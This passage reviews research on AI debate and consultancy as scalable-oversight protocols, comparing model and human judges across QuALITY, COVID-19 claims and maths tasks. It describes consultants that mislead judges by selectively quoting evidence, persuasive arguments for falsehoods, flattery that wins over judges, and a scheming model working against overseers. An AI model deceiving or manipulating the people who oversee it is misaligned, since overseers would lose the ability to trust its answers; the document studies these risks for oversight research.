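Julian Michael, who led the study that introduced consultancy, praised the debate result in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, but saw a problem with the consultancy result. He said the model judge believed the consultant "like, 90 percent of the time". He gave this round figure from memory, but it fits the published accuracy of 54%. If the judge's average acceptance rate was 90%, it accepted about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones.

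A judge who knew that half the consultants were wrong should accept about half of their answers. So some of consultancy's failure is due to this particular judge, and a more sceptical one might do better. Michael said that in follow-up work his team trained a judge to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Debate was still the only protocol in which accuracy rose significantly as the advocates got stronger. This finding is weaker than Khan and colleagues', because accuracy under the other protocols may have stayed flat rather than fallen.

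I doubt that a stricter threshold would have rescued the original judge, though.

When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts the judge was most confident about, accuracy in consultancy still wasn't high. The judge's confidence was a poor guide to whether the consultant was right, and changing the confidence threshold can't fix that.

Dan Valentine, another co-author of the study, described a related check that isn't in the paper. The team had GPT-4 judge transcripts from Michael and colleagues' earlier study, in which people argued. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed much more often in debate than in consultancy. The verdict seems to depend more on how trusting the judge is when there is only one advocate.

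### Is a consultant who is wrong half the time a fair comparison?

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected to assigning the consultant its answer at random. He proposed training a consultant that picks its own side, with a reward equal to the judge's stated probability that this side is right. After training, the consultant's pick is the final answer, so the judge is no longer needed.

Roger argues that if the best case for the right answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the wrong one, a consultant trained to be convincing gets more reward by picking the right answer, whatever it would prefer to do. This would apply even to a model that is scheming, which means working against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. Suppose that on every question the judge would put 95% on the right answer if the consultant argued for it, and 87% on the wrong answer if the consultant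 argued for that. If the consultant were assigned each side half the time, the judge would put an average of 54% on the truth. A consultant that picked its own side to get the higher reward would pick the right answer every time.

Roger also thinks open consultancy could beat debate when judges are noisy. In his example, the right answer is more convincing on average by a fifth of a standard deviation, but the judge's reaction to each argument varies unpredictably. The judge in a debate then picks the right side only about 56% of the time, while a consultant that can't predict the noise does best by always arguing for the truth. The example assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with the consultant trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both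 debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues let their consultants choose a side but didn't train them to be convincing, so Roger doesn't count their results as a test of his proposal.

Khan replied that the scheme depends on true answers being more convincing, and that nothing guarantees this without an opponent. He thinks much of the benefit of debate comes from the two arguments interacting, which Roger's example assumes away. To see the problem, suppose the judge gives only verdicts. It would accept whichever side the consultant argues on 87% of the questions, only the right side on 8%, and neither side on 5%. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are again 95% and 87%, but lying hurts the consultant's chances on only 8% of the questions. On the others, a schemer could pick the wrong answer without penalty, while a randomly assigned consultant would at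 least be right half the time. Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, and changed his claim that it "always" beats ordinary consultancy to "usually". He maintained that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

Michael defended the random assignment on different grounds, as a way to measure what the judge learns rather than a practical way to answer questions. If a model trained with RLHF is right 90% of the time, a judge who defers to it completely scores 90% without supervising anything. When every protocol starts at 50%, any accuracy above that has to come from what the judge learned. He added that open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the model chooses the answer it expects to win with and defends it against the next most likely one. Roger hadn't considered this and agreed. He accepted assigned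 consultancy as a "debugging baseline", useful for finding out whether debate works at all, but not as the best alternative to debate.

Open consultancy and consultancy with a randomly assigned answer model different aspects of RLHF, so both are reasonable to study but suit different questions. Roger points out that RLHF already looks a lot like open consultancy, because the model chooses its answer and training rewards it for pleasing the rater. Random assignment models the worst case of RLHF, as Michael and colleagues intended.

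Researchers still use both assigned answers and answers the consultant generated. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) assigns the consultant a random answer to make the comparison fair, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also assigns the consultant its side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consultants defend answers they generated themselves, and adding a second consultant didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate.

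### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Their example is a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would look better than any real oversight with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight. Random consultancy fixes this but is too easy to beat. If debate does better, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

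They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. Run the protocol once with the model arguing for the right answer, and let R now be the probability that the judge gives to that answer. Run it again with the model arguing for the wrong answer, and let W be the probability that the judge gives to that one. The agent score difference is

ln R − ln W

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 0.29. A positive difference means the model gets a higher reward for telling the truth. The measure requires no assumption about how often the model would lie. It also works for direct answering, where the model gets a higher reward for agreeing with what the judge already believes.

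Roger prefers to measure the incentive in log-odds, the logarithm of R / (1 − R), which can change the conclusion. The table applies both measures to three invented consultants.

| Consultant | R | W | Accuracy with assigned answers | Agent score difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improvement | 85% | 55% | 65% | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Improved | 95% | 87% | 54% | 0.09 | 1.0 |
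| Improved differently | 99% | 92% | 53.5% | 0.07 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the judge is barely more accurate than chance and the agent score difference is close to zero, but a consultant rewarded in log-odds has a stronger incentive to tell the truth than before. Roger expected the consultants in Khan and colleagues' study to follow this pattern as N grew. So whether persuasion weakens the incentive to be honest depends partly on how training converts the judge's probability into a reward.

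Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five versions of stronger models, some with a calculator, as the advocates. They scored with a quadratic version of the measure, which avoids infinite values. By the paper's definition, this version simplifies to 2 × (R − W), so it ranks consultancies in the same order as the accuracy formula does. It also puts other protocols on the same scale. Debate scored about 1.4 and direct answering, without a consultant, scored 1.24, while the four versions of consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

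A single advocate wasn't always harmful. A condition in which the judge read one argument and couldn't ask questions scored 1.23, about the same as direct answering. In that condition, as in debate, more persuasive advocates had a stronger incentive to be truthful, while consultancy showed no clear trend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation gave the consultant a chance to manipulate the judge. This conflicts with Khan and colleagues' finding that more rounds of questioning helped. The instructions also differed. The consultants were told to care only about convincing the judge, while the advocates who wrote a single argument were told that an opponent would argue the other side. With five advocates and one small judge, the trends are too uncertain to be conclusive, but they are a reason not to assume that the falling line on QuALITY holds for single advocates in general.

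### What a margin over consultancy can show

In random consultancy, the judge questions a single advocate whose choice of answer gives no information about which answer is correct. Debate, which has two opposed advocates, beat it by about 22 points on QuALITY with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. This is good evidence that an opponent protects a trusting judge from an advocate who is wrong. It isn't evidence that debate beats asking a mostly honest model for its own answer, or that it would beat a consultant trained in the way Roger proposes.

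Debate's margin over consultancy is also a poor guide to whether persuasion helps debate. If debate accuracy stayed at 70% while consultancy accuracy fell from 65% to 54%, the margin would grow from 5 points to 16, even though the debaters' extra skill had not helped the judge. The evidence that persuasion helps has to come from debate accuracy rising as the debaters improve, and from its lead over the accuracy of a judge who answers alone.

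## Do human judges respond as model judges do?

Human judges get more answers right after a debate than after a consultancy, as model judges did on QuALITY, but they do much better than model judges when they hear only one advocate. Few experiments with human judges have varied the debaters' skill, so it is less clear whether more persuasive debaters make people more accurate.

### Early experiments with human debaters

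In the first attempts, human judges did no better with debaters' arguments than without them. For *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for the right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Other people, who didn't have full access to the story, read the arguments and chose an answer. In a follow-up, each side got a second turn, and the arguments still didn't help.

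In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested judges who could not see any of the story but could question the debaters. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no such advantage. The human advocates were more skilled than GPT-4, and with them debate was more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern when they made model advocates more persuasive. But the comparison between people and GPT-4 has only two levels of skill, and the two differ in many ways besides debating skill.

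The failure with GPT-4 may also have had less to do with the model than it seemed. Before their main test, Khan and colleagues ran pilot experiments with human judges, the earliest of which used a version of GPT-4 with no best-of-N sampling or other help. Debate beat consultancy in every pilot that compared them, and accuracy never fell below 86% in debates that judges only read. One difference was that Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, because Michael and colleagues had found that judges tended to end debates and consultancies too early.

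### People judging GPT-4-Turbo

For their main test, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation service and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with other judges and how well they explained their verdicts. They ignored accuracy because selecting accurate judges requires an answer key, which a real overseer wouldn't have. After the initial training, the judges never learned whether their verdicts were right.

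Each judge got 47 questions, each about a different story, and the group made 953 judgements in four weeks. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, the strongest version in the study. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. In a separate experiment with 24 other questions, judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time. The 28-point gain from debate over no arguments is probably too large to be explained by the difference in questions.

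The 88% is close to the accuracy of people who read the story. In the original QuALITY study, annotators who had the text got 89% on the dataset's hard questions. Khan and colleagues expect readers to do somewhat better on the questions in their study, because they kept only those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly.

People were more accurate judges than GPT-4-Turbo under every protocol, and the difference was largest in consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points without an opposing debater, from 76% in debate to 54% in consultancy, while people's fell 10 points, from 88% to 78%. By the formula in the previous section, GPT-4-Turbo accepted the consultant's answer 8 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 56 points for people. A consultant who was wrong half the time barely helped GPT-4-Turbo but raised people's accuracy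 from 60% to 78%.

After a debate, people tended to be underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts. In debates without questions from the judge, discarding human verdicts with less than 75% confidence would have left 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy. Pooling verdicts from several people raised accuracy under every protocol, and in debate it rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Majority voting didn't help the model judge in consultancy, which suggested that the consultant misled it consistently. Human judges seem to make more varied mistakes, although the comparison is imperfect because the human votes came from different people and the model's votes were repeated samples from one model.

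Asking questions didn't help human judges much. In half of the experiment, judges could question the debaters or the consultant after each round, and in the other half they read a finished transcript. Accuracy in debate was the same in both halves. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate toward whatever is still in doubt. The result is convenient for using debate at scale, because reading a transcript takes less time than taking part.

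### Did more persuasive debaters help people?

Khan and colleagues tested this in one additional experiment. They chose two debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, whose Elo ratings of 79 and −60 were lower than the 141 of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. These ratings came from a tournament scored by model judges. Human judges made 519 judgements on 32 questions, and they were significantly less accurate after debates between copies of either lower-rated model than after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

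The direction agrees with the results from model judges, but three debaters are weak evidence of a trend. The two weaker debaters gave very similar results, even though 139 rating points separate them and only 62 separate Claude 2.1 from GPT-4-Turbo. If people had responded as the model judges did, accuracy should have fallen much further with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. Some of the persuasiveness that best-of-N adds may therefore have no effect on human readers, since GPT-4-Turbo picked the arguments.

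The base models also differ in each case, so, as in the tournament, the debates could be better because the models read better. The pilots provide a rough check. They went from plain GPT-4 to GPT-4-Turbo with various kinds of optimisation, and judge accuracy in debates without questions stayed between 86% and 92%. In the main test, which used the most heavily optimised debaters, judges were 88% accurate. The question sets were different each time, which makes small gains hard to see, but nothing here indicates that best-of-N by itself, which gave the best evidence for persuasion with model judges, made people more accurate.

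With human judges, there is decent evidence that better models make better debates, but very little evidence on whether making a given model more persuasive improves its debates.

### Where the wrong verdicts came from

The human judges reached 161 wrong verdicts. For each one, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story, then labelled one or more causes of the error.

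| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer chose poor evidence | 67% | 13% |
| The side with the right answer didn't respond adequately to its opponent | 26% | – |
| The right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a wrong consultant | – | 74% |
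| The judge believed a wrong consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |

In most of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater argued badly. Often it didn't quote a line from the story that proved the right answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Sometimes it repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead of finding a new one. Khan and colleagues infer that the debaters limit accuracy and that more skilled ones would raise it further.

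This is plausible but a little one-sided. The researchers asked what the honest debater could have done better when the verdict was wrong, but not whether a better liar could have reversed the correct verdicts. Presumably some of those 88% were correct because the dishonest debater missed its best passage. A more skilled pair would fix both kinds of mistake, and the error analysis doesn't show which effect is larger.

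The consultancy errors are easier to interpret. Judges rarely fell for a consultant with no case. Far more often, the wrong consultant found real quotations that seemed to fit its answer and left out the ones that contradicted it. When the judge asked for contrary evidence, the consultant gave none, but an honest consultant with none to give would have done the same, so the judge couldn't tell the two apart. In an invented example, a judge asks whether anything was wrong in Maren's hold. A consultant hiding a fire says no, and so does an honest consultant whose story has no fire. A more skilled consultant would be better at choosing what to quote and what to omit, and no amount of scepticism from the judge would solve the problem entirely.

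Sixteen of the judges filled in a questionnaire partway through the pilots. Consistent with this emphasis on evidence, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Three quarters found debates easier to judge than consultancies.

### Judges who already believe something

Real overseers will often have opinions about the subject of a debate, unlike the judges in these experiments, who had none about obscure science fiction. In 2018 Irving and colleagues worried that people would simply side with the debater who agreed with them.

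*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with claims about COVID-19. The study selected 68 of the 650 people it surveyed, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. Many were hard to judge even for someone with generally accurate beliefs. For example, a person who thinks masks work might wrongly reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones do.

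GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants and could cite reference sources. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence level, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then gave a final verdict. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy.

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. The difference between the groups came from consultancy:

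| Judges' prior beliefs | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). This study is therefore good evidence that debate protects people with mainstream beliefs from a misleading advocate, but only weak evidence that it protects sceptics. It doesn't suggest that prior beliefs stop debate from working, since sceptics gained as much from debate as mainstream judges did.

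Debate's 15-point advantage among mainstream judges came almost entirely from judges keeping correct answers they already had. In both protocols, about 15% of sessions ended with a judge who had started wrong and finished right. But in 22.9% of consultancies a judge who had started right finished wrong, compared with 8.6% of debates. When a consultant arguing for the wrong answer contradicted a mainstream judge who had the right one, the judge switched to the wrong answer 60% of the time.

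Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancies. Unlike the judges in the QuALITY trial, they were overconfident after debates as well. Already having views on a topic probably makes people more confident.

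Model judges did about as well as people on claims about COVID-19. After debates, models without special instructions scored 69.8%, and those instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%. On QuALITY, people had been clearly better. The likely explanation is that the models' training data includes claims about COVID-19 but not the QuALITY stories, which the judges hadn't read.

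#### Asking each person only once

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a 2026 experiment in which 507 participants each judged a single case. In the COVID-19 study, each person judged several claims, so what they learned in one session could have affected the next. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The team also chose them so that about half the judges would begin with a false general belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to accept a false claim about American policy toward them.

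Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three turns per side and 100 words per turn. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, their accuracy did not really change (51.25% to 48.75%). The weaker models that judged the same kind of debates mostly did not become more accurate.

These percentages match 38 and then 53 correct judges out of 92 in debate, and 41 and then 39 out of 80 in consultancy. The debate group happened to start well below chance, which left it more room to improve. Final accuracy was 9 points higher in debate than in consultancy, with a standard error of nearly 8 points. The evidence that judges improved within the debate group is good, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is much weaker here than in the QuALITY trial.

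The team also tested whether people had learned something or had only picked a winner. Some judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another subtopic of the same development. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, almost exactly matching that of judges who answered the question under debate. But the gain wasn't statistically significant, and a confidence interval from 49% to 67% is consistent with no transfer.

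Pooling judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than having judges discuss the debate. When the researchers pooled individual verdicts after the debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion left group accuracy unchanged at about 62%. Here too, more confident judges were more accurate. Accuracy was 61.3% among all judges of debates on their own subtopic and 74% among those who were at least 75% confident.

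Four studies have compared debate and consultancy with human judges, each on different material. In every study, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate (84% to 74%, 88% to 78%, 70% to 60% and 58% to 49%). Their accuracy with debate was 88% when a program checked every quotation against a hidden story, 70% when debaters cited sources, and 58% when debaters argued from general knowledge about unfamiliar science. The questions, judges and debaters also differed between studies, but this order is what one would expect if people benefit mostly from evidence they can trust.

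#### Knowing what the AI thinks

In all these experiments, the judge had no reason to favour either side, because the researchers assigned the answers. In practice, an overseer might know which answer the AI actually gave and assume it is probably right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half only talked to the model. The other half first read its arguments for both possible answers, a kind of debate in which the two sides don't respond to each other, and then talked to it.

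Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a small loss of accuracy on the rest can cancel the gain. Presenting both sides encourages people to doubt the model, which helps only when the model is wrong. In a second study by the same team, people checked long answers by searching online and became more confident in them, whether or not the answers were correct.

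This doesn't refute the debate results, because Recchia and colleagues tested only simple protocols in which the two sides never answered each other. But it does reveal a drawback that the usual set-up doesn't show, because a protocol here has to beat the 75% that anyone gets by agreeing with the model. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which had found that people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the earlier success may have come from people who answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

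### Is the truth easier to argue to people?

Studies of persuasion by a single AI can test directly whether people are easier to persuade of true answers than false ones, by comparing how often the AI convinces them of each.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants gave their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. The advisor was usually a language model whose instructions allowed it to make false statements. The researchers counted how often people who had disagreed with the advisor came to agree with it.

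In the first experiment, the critical question for each participant was one they had felt unsure about, and their confidence averaged 21%. GPT-4.5 persuaded 76% of people when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood. The difference isn't significant, but there is no sign that true claims were more persuasive. The second experiment repeated this without telling participants whether they had been right, and true and false claims were again equally persuasive on the critical question.

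When people got no feedback on whether the model was right, a model that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations persuaded 89% of them in the fifth, about the same as a model that had been right every time (90%). With feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%. Researchers want debate for overseers who never find out the right answers, and those overseers are in the same position as the people without feedback.

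Truth had an advantage when people were already sure. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the advisor's track record couldn't confound the comparison. Their fitted model puts the truth advantage at about 1 point for people who began 50% confident and about 17 points for those who began 90% confident. Most of the increase comes from people who were initially right, whose chance of being talked out of the correct answer fell from 82% to 60% as their confidence rose from 50% to 90%. People who were confidently wrong were nearly as easy to persuade as people who were hesitantly wrong.

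This truth advantage is slightly disappointing because it means that people who know the answer can often hold on to it. Similarly, in the COVID-19 study, debate mainly helped mainstream judges keep their correct beliefs. Supervising a model that knows more than the judge, however, requires the judge to recognise the truth in an argument about something they don't know.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders on questions people were around 90% confident about. A similar calculation is possible for the consultants in the COVID-19 study by counting only judges who initially disagreed with their consultant.

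| Persuader and audience | Success arguing for the truth | Success arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, unsure participants | 76% | 82% | −6 points |
| GPT-5, confident participants | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| People, confident participants | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-4o citing sources, COVID-19 claims | 75% | 51% | 24 points |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than people on both sides, by 13 points when it argued for the truth and by 30 points when it argued for a falsehood. This resembles the result for consultants in the previous section, where better arguments helped wrong answers more. A ceiling on success rates can't fully explain the gap here. If it did, GPT-5's two leads would be equal when converted to rating points, but they are roughly 110 for true claims and 215 for false ones.

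The sample is small, however, with 263 critical conversations in total. Jones and colleagues report that the difference between the human and model truth advantages isn't significant (p = 0.271). The model's advantage of 15 points just misses significance (p = 0.060). The truth advantage looks smaller for models, but researchers should check this with more participants.

One reason for the difference may be that people are bad at defending what they don't believe. Human persuaders assigned a false answer succeeded 43% of the time when they had originally given that answer, but only 26% of the time when they had rejected it. Some of them also conceded, and 41% of the human concessions came in the first message. GPT-4.5 conceded too, nearly always in conversations where it was defending a falsehood, and without those conversations the pooled truth advantage drops just below significance. GPT-5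 never conceded in 702 conversations. As Khan and colleagues found with their debaters, some of the apparent advantage of truth comes from persuaders' reluctance to defend falsehoods.

Across the experiments, flattery was the behaviour most closely associated with winning. A model that flattered the participant in its opening message was more likely to win, even after the researchers accounted for how much the participant had disagreed. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. If it is, human judges would reward flattery much as the model judges rewarded length, and it would help a debater equally with either answer.

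None of these participants heard from an opponent, and they were not allowed to look anything up. People who questioned a consultant about a hidden story could rely on a program that verified each quotation, and they accepted far more right answers than wrong ones. With an opponent as well, they reached 88% accuracy, although nearly all of them must have started out unsure. So people probably favor the truth in debate because they have an opponent and evidence they can check, more than because they are generally good at spotting false arguments. Jones and colleagues' third experiment suggests how much conversation matters by itself. When an advisor only stated an answer, people followed true and false hints about equally often (25% and 32%). When it argued in conversation and participants got no feedback, it won 81% of disagreements when its claim was true and 48% when its claim was false.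 That comparison mixes the truth of the claim with the advisor's record, but the record had no effect on the final question when participants got no feedback.

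## Does the gain hold when the judge lacks skill and not information?

In most of the experiments so far, the judge couldn't see the text, so a better debater could help just by finding a better passage. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may surpass the people who supervise them in ways other than knowledge. In their study, judges did best when they saw only quotations, without any arguments. If debate helps mostly by giving the judge facts, more persuasive debaters should help much less when the judge can see everything the debaters see.

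Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. One debater argues for $100. The other argues for $96, because 20% of $80 is $16. The honest debater has no story to quote from but can point out that taking 20% off $96 gives $76.80, not $80. This debate can help only a judge who would miss the mistake alone but can work out 20% of $96. In Maren's story, by contrast, almost any judge who can read could use the line about the smoke.

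### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of gap. They took 128 questions from each of nine existing question sets and paired each correct answer with a random wrong one. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. These were QuALITY; BoolQ, which has questions about short articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that comes with an article explaining the answer.

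In five other sets, the judge and the debaters saw the same material. These sets covered college-level general knowledge, questions chosen to test truthfulness (TruthfulQA), artificial logic puzzles, school mathematics, and GPQA without the article. The ninth set added images, which both the judge and the debaters could see.

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. Debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters used best-of-4 sampling. The judges were Gemma 7B, a small open model; GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were about equally good; and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

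Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues don't make much of this, since a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. The comparison with a judge who answers alone is more informative:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden article | Debate against direct answering, same material, no images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
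| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The last column is roughly what you would expect from the coat example. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit from the arguments. Pro 1.5 had nothing to gain from arguments made by copies of itself, and a good case for a wrong answer could only distract it. Debate clearly helped only one of the two judges in between. Kenton and colleagues describe the benefit on these tasks as small or absent. On the questions with images, which only Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering also didn't differ significantly.

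When there was an article, every judge was most accurate when it could read it. Even Gemma 7B was more accurate after reading the article than after a debate about it between stronger models. So the large gain on QuALITY depends on the researchers keeping the article from the judge, and a real overseer who could read the source should usually do so.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training partly explains the weak results. Developers train chatbots to answer questions and choose training methods by the models' scores on question benchmarks, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Training the judges for it might help, but simpler remedies didn't. Showing the judge six examples of judged debates made no significant difference, although four examples had added about six points in Khan and colleagues' study. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict made it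 less accurate or had no effect. The researchers guess that a weak judge relies on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript.

### When the model picks its own answer

The same study compared open debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations for both. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gives when asked directly. For open debate, they treated the debater arguing for the model's own answer as the protagonist.

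In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced when the consultant had picked the right answer and when it had picked the wrong one. In open debate, the judge sided with the protagonist less often, so it rejected more wrong answers but also some right ones.

Which protocol is more accurate then depends on how often the model is right. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers whether they are right or wrong, but in open debate accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the model is right on 88% of questions, accuracy is about 80% in consultancy and 78% in debate. If the model is right on only 60%, accuracy is 58% in consultancy and 72% in debate. The two protocols are equally accurate when the model is right about 83% of the time.

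The results are consistent with this. On the tasks with a hidden article, the judge was more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. The model could read the article before choosing an answer, so it was probably right more often on those tasks. On the other tasks, the judge's accuracy was roughly equal under the two methods.

Kenton and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't the main concern if the verdicts will train the model. In the invented example with an 88% model, the judge approves about 11 wrong answers per 100 questions in consultancy and about 5 in debate, and each approval rewards the model for a mistake. This seems a good reason to prefer debate even when it scores slightly lower, though the judge rejects twice as many right answers in debate as in consultancy.

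### Do stronger debaters still help?

None of this varies the debaters' skill. To compare debaters of different skill, Kenton and colleagues rated five: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. The debates had only opening arguments, and Pro 1.5 judged them.

All five debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer, so each had a truth advantage. On the tasks with a hidden article, this advantage grew slightly with the debater's rating, and the judge's accuracy rose too. On the tasks where everyone saw the same material, the truth advantage showed no clear trend, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy was about the same with every debater. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect marginal and add that Khan and colleagues' finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY.

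This evidence against persuasion is weaker than it appears, because Pro 1.5 was at least as capable as every debater it judged. On the tasks without a hidden article, it had no skill gap to overcome and could often have answered correctly whatever Gemma 7B wrote. The researchers repeated the analysis with Pro 1.0 as the judge and got somewhat similar results, but only the two versions of Pro 1.5 were clearly stronger than that judge. The ratings also come from only 512 sampled match-ups across all the tasks.

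The best-of-N result is harder to explain away. Best-of-4 raised Pro 1.5's rating, but using a single sample instead didn't substantially lower the judge's accuracy. This looks like the second row of the table in the first section, where a debater gains equally on both sides and the judge's accuracy doesn't improve. Since best-of-N is meant to stand in for training, Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

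Two differences from the QuALITY study might matter, though. Khan and colleagues went up to best-of-16 for their strongest results and had a copy of the judge choose the argument. Kenton and colleagues stopped at best-of-4 and had the debater model choose by comparing its own arguments, and an argument that Pro 1.5 rates highly may not persuade GPT-3.5.

Another group repeated the ratings experiment on 100 school mathematics problems, using more debaters. They generated a wrong answer and a false proof for each problem, then had seven models hold single-round debates before four judges. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat direct answering. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

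The ratings themselves were odd. The table shows where four of the seven debaters ranked with each judge, with 1 as the most persuasive:

| Debater | Llama 2 7B judging | Llama 3 8B judging | GPT-3.5 Turbo judging | GPT-4o judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

GPT-4o was among the best of the models at math, but no judge, including GPT-4o itself, ranked it higher than fifth. Judges also tended to prefer related models. Both GPT judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, and Llama 2 7B ranked a larger Llama model first. Kenton and colleagues suspected a similar bias when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest.

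On QuALITY, a debater's rating mostly reflected how well it found evidence. Here the rating seems to reflect something else, perhaps style, so there is little reason to expect accuracy to rise with it. GPT-4o may also have argued halfheartedly for false proofs, as Khan and colleagues' models sometimes did. Losing those debates would lower its rating, but the judge would be right each time. That could flatten the relation between persuasiveness and accuracy even if persuasion helped. With 100 problems and seven debaters, the experiment is too small to distinguish these explanations.

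*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a similarly flat result on TruthfulQA, where the debaters' performance stayed constant while the judge's performance rose with the judge's general ability. The researchers find this promising because it suggests that a good overseer can remain effective against extremely persuasive models. That is a fair reading, but although better debaters didn't lower the judge's accuracy, they didn't raise it either.

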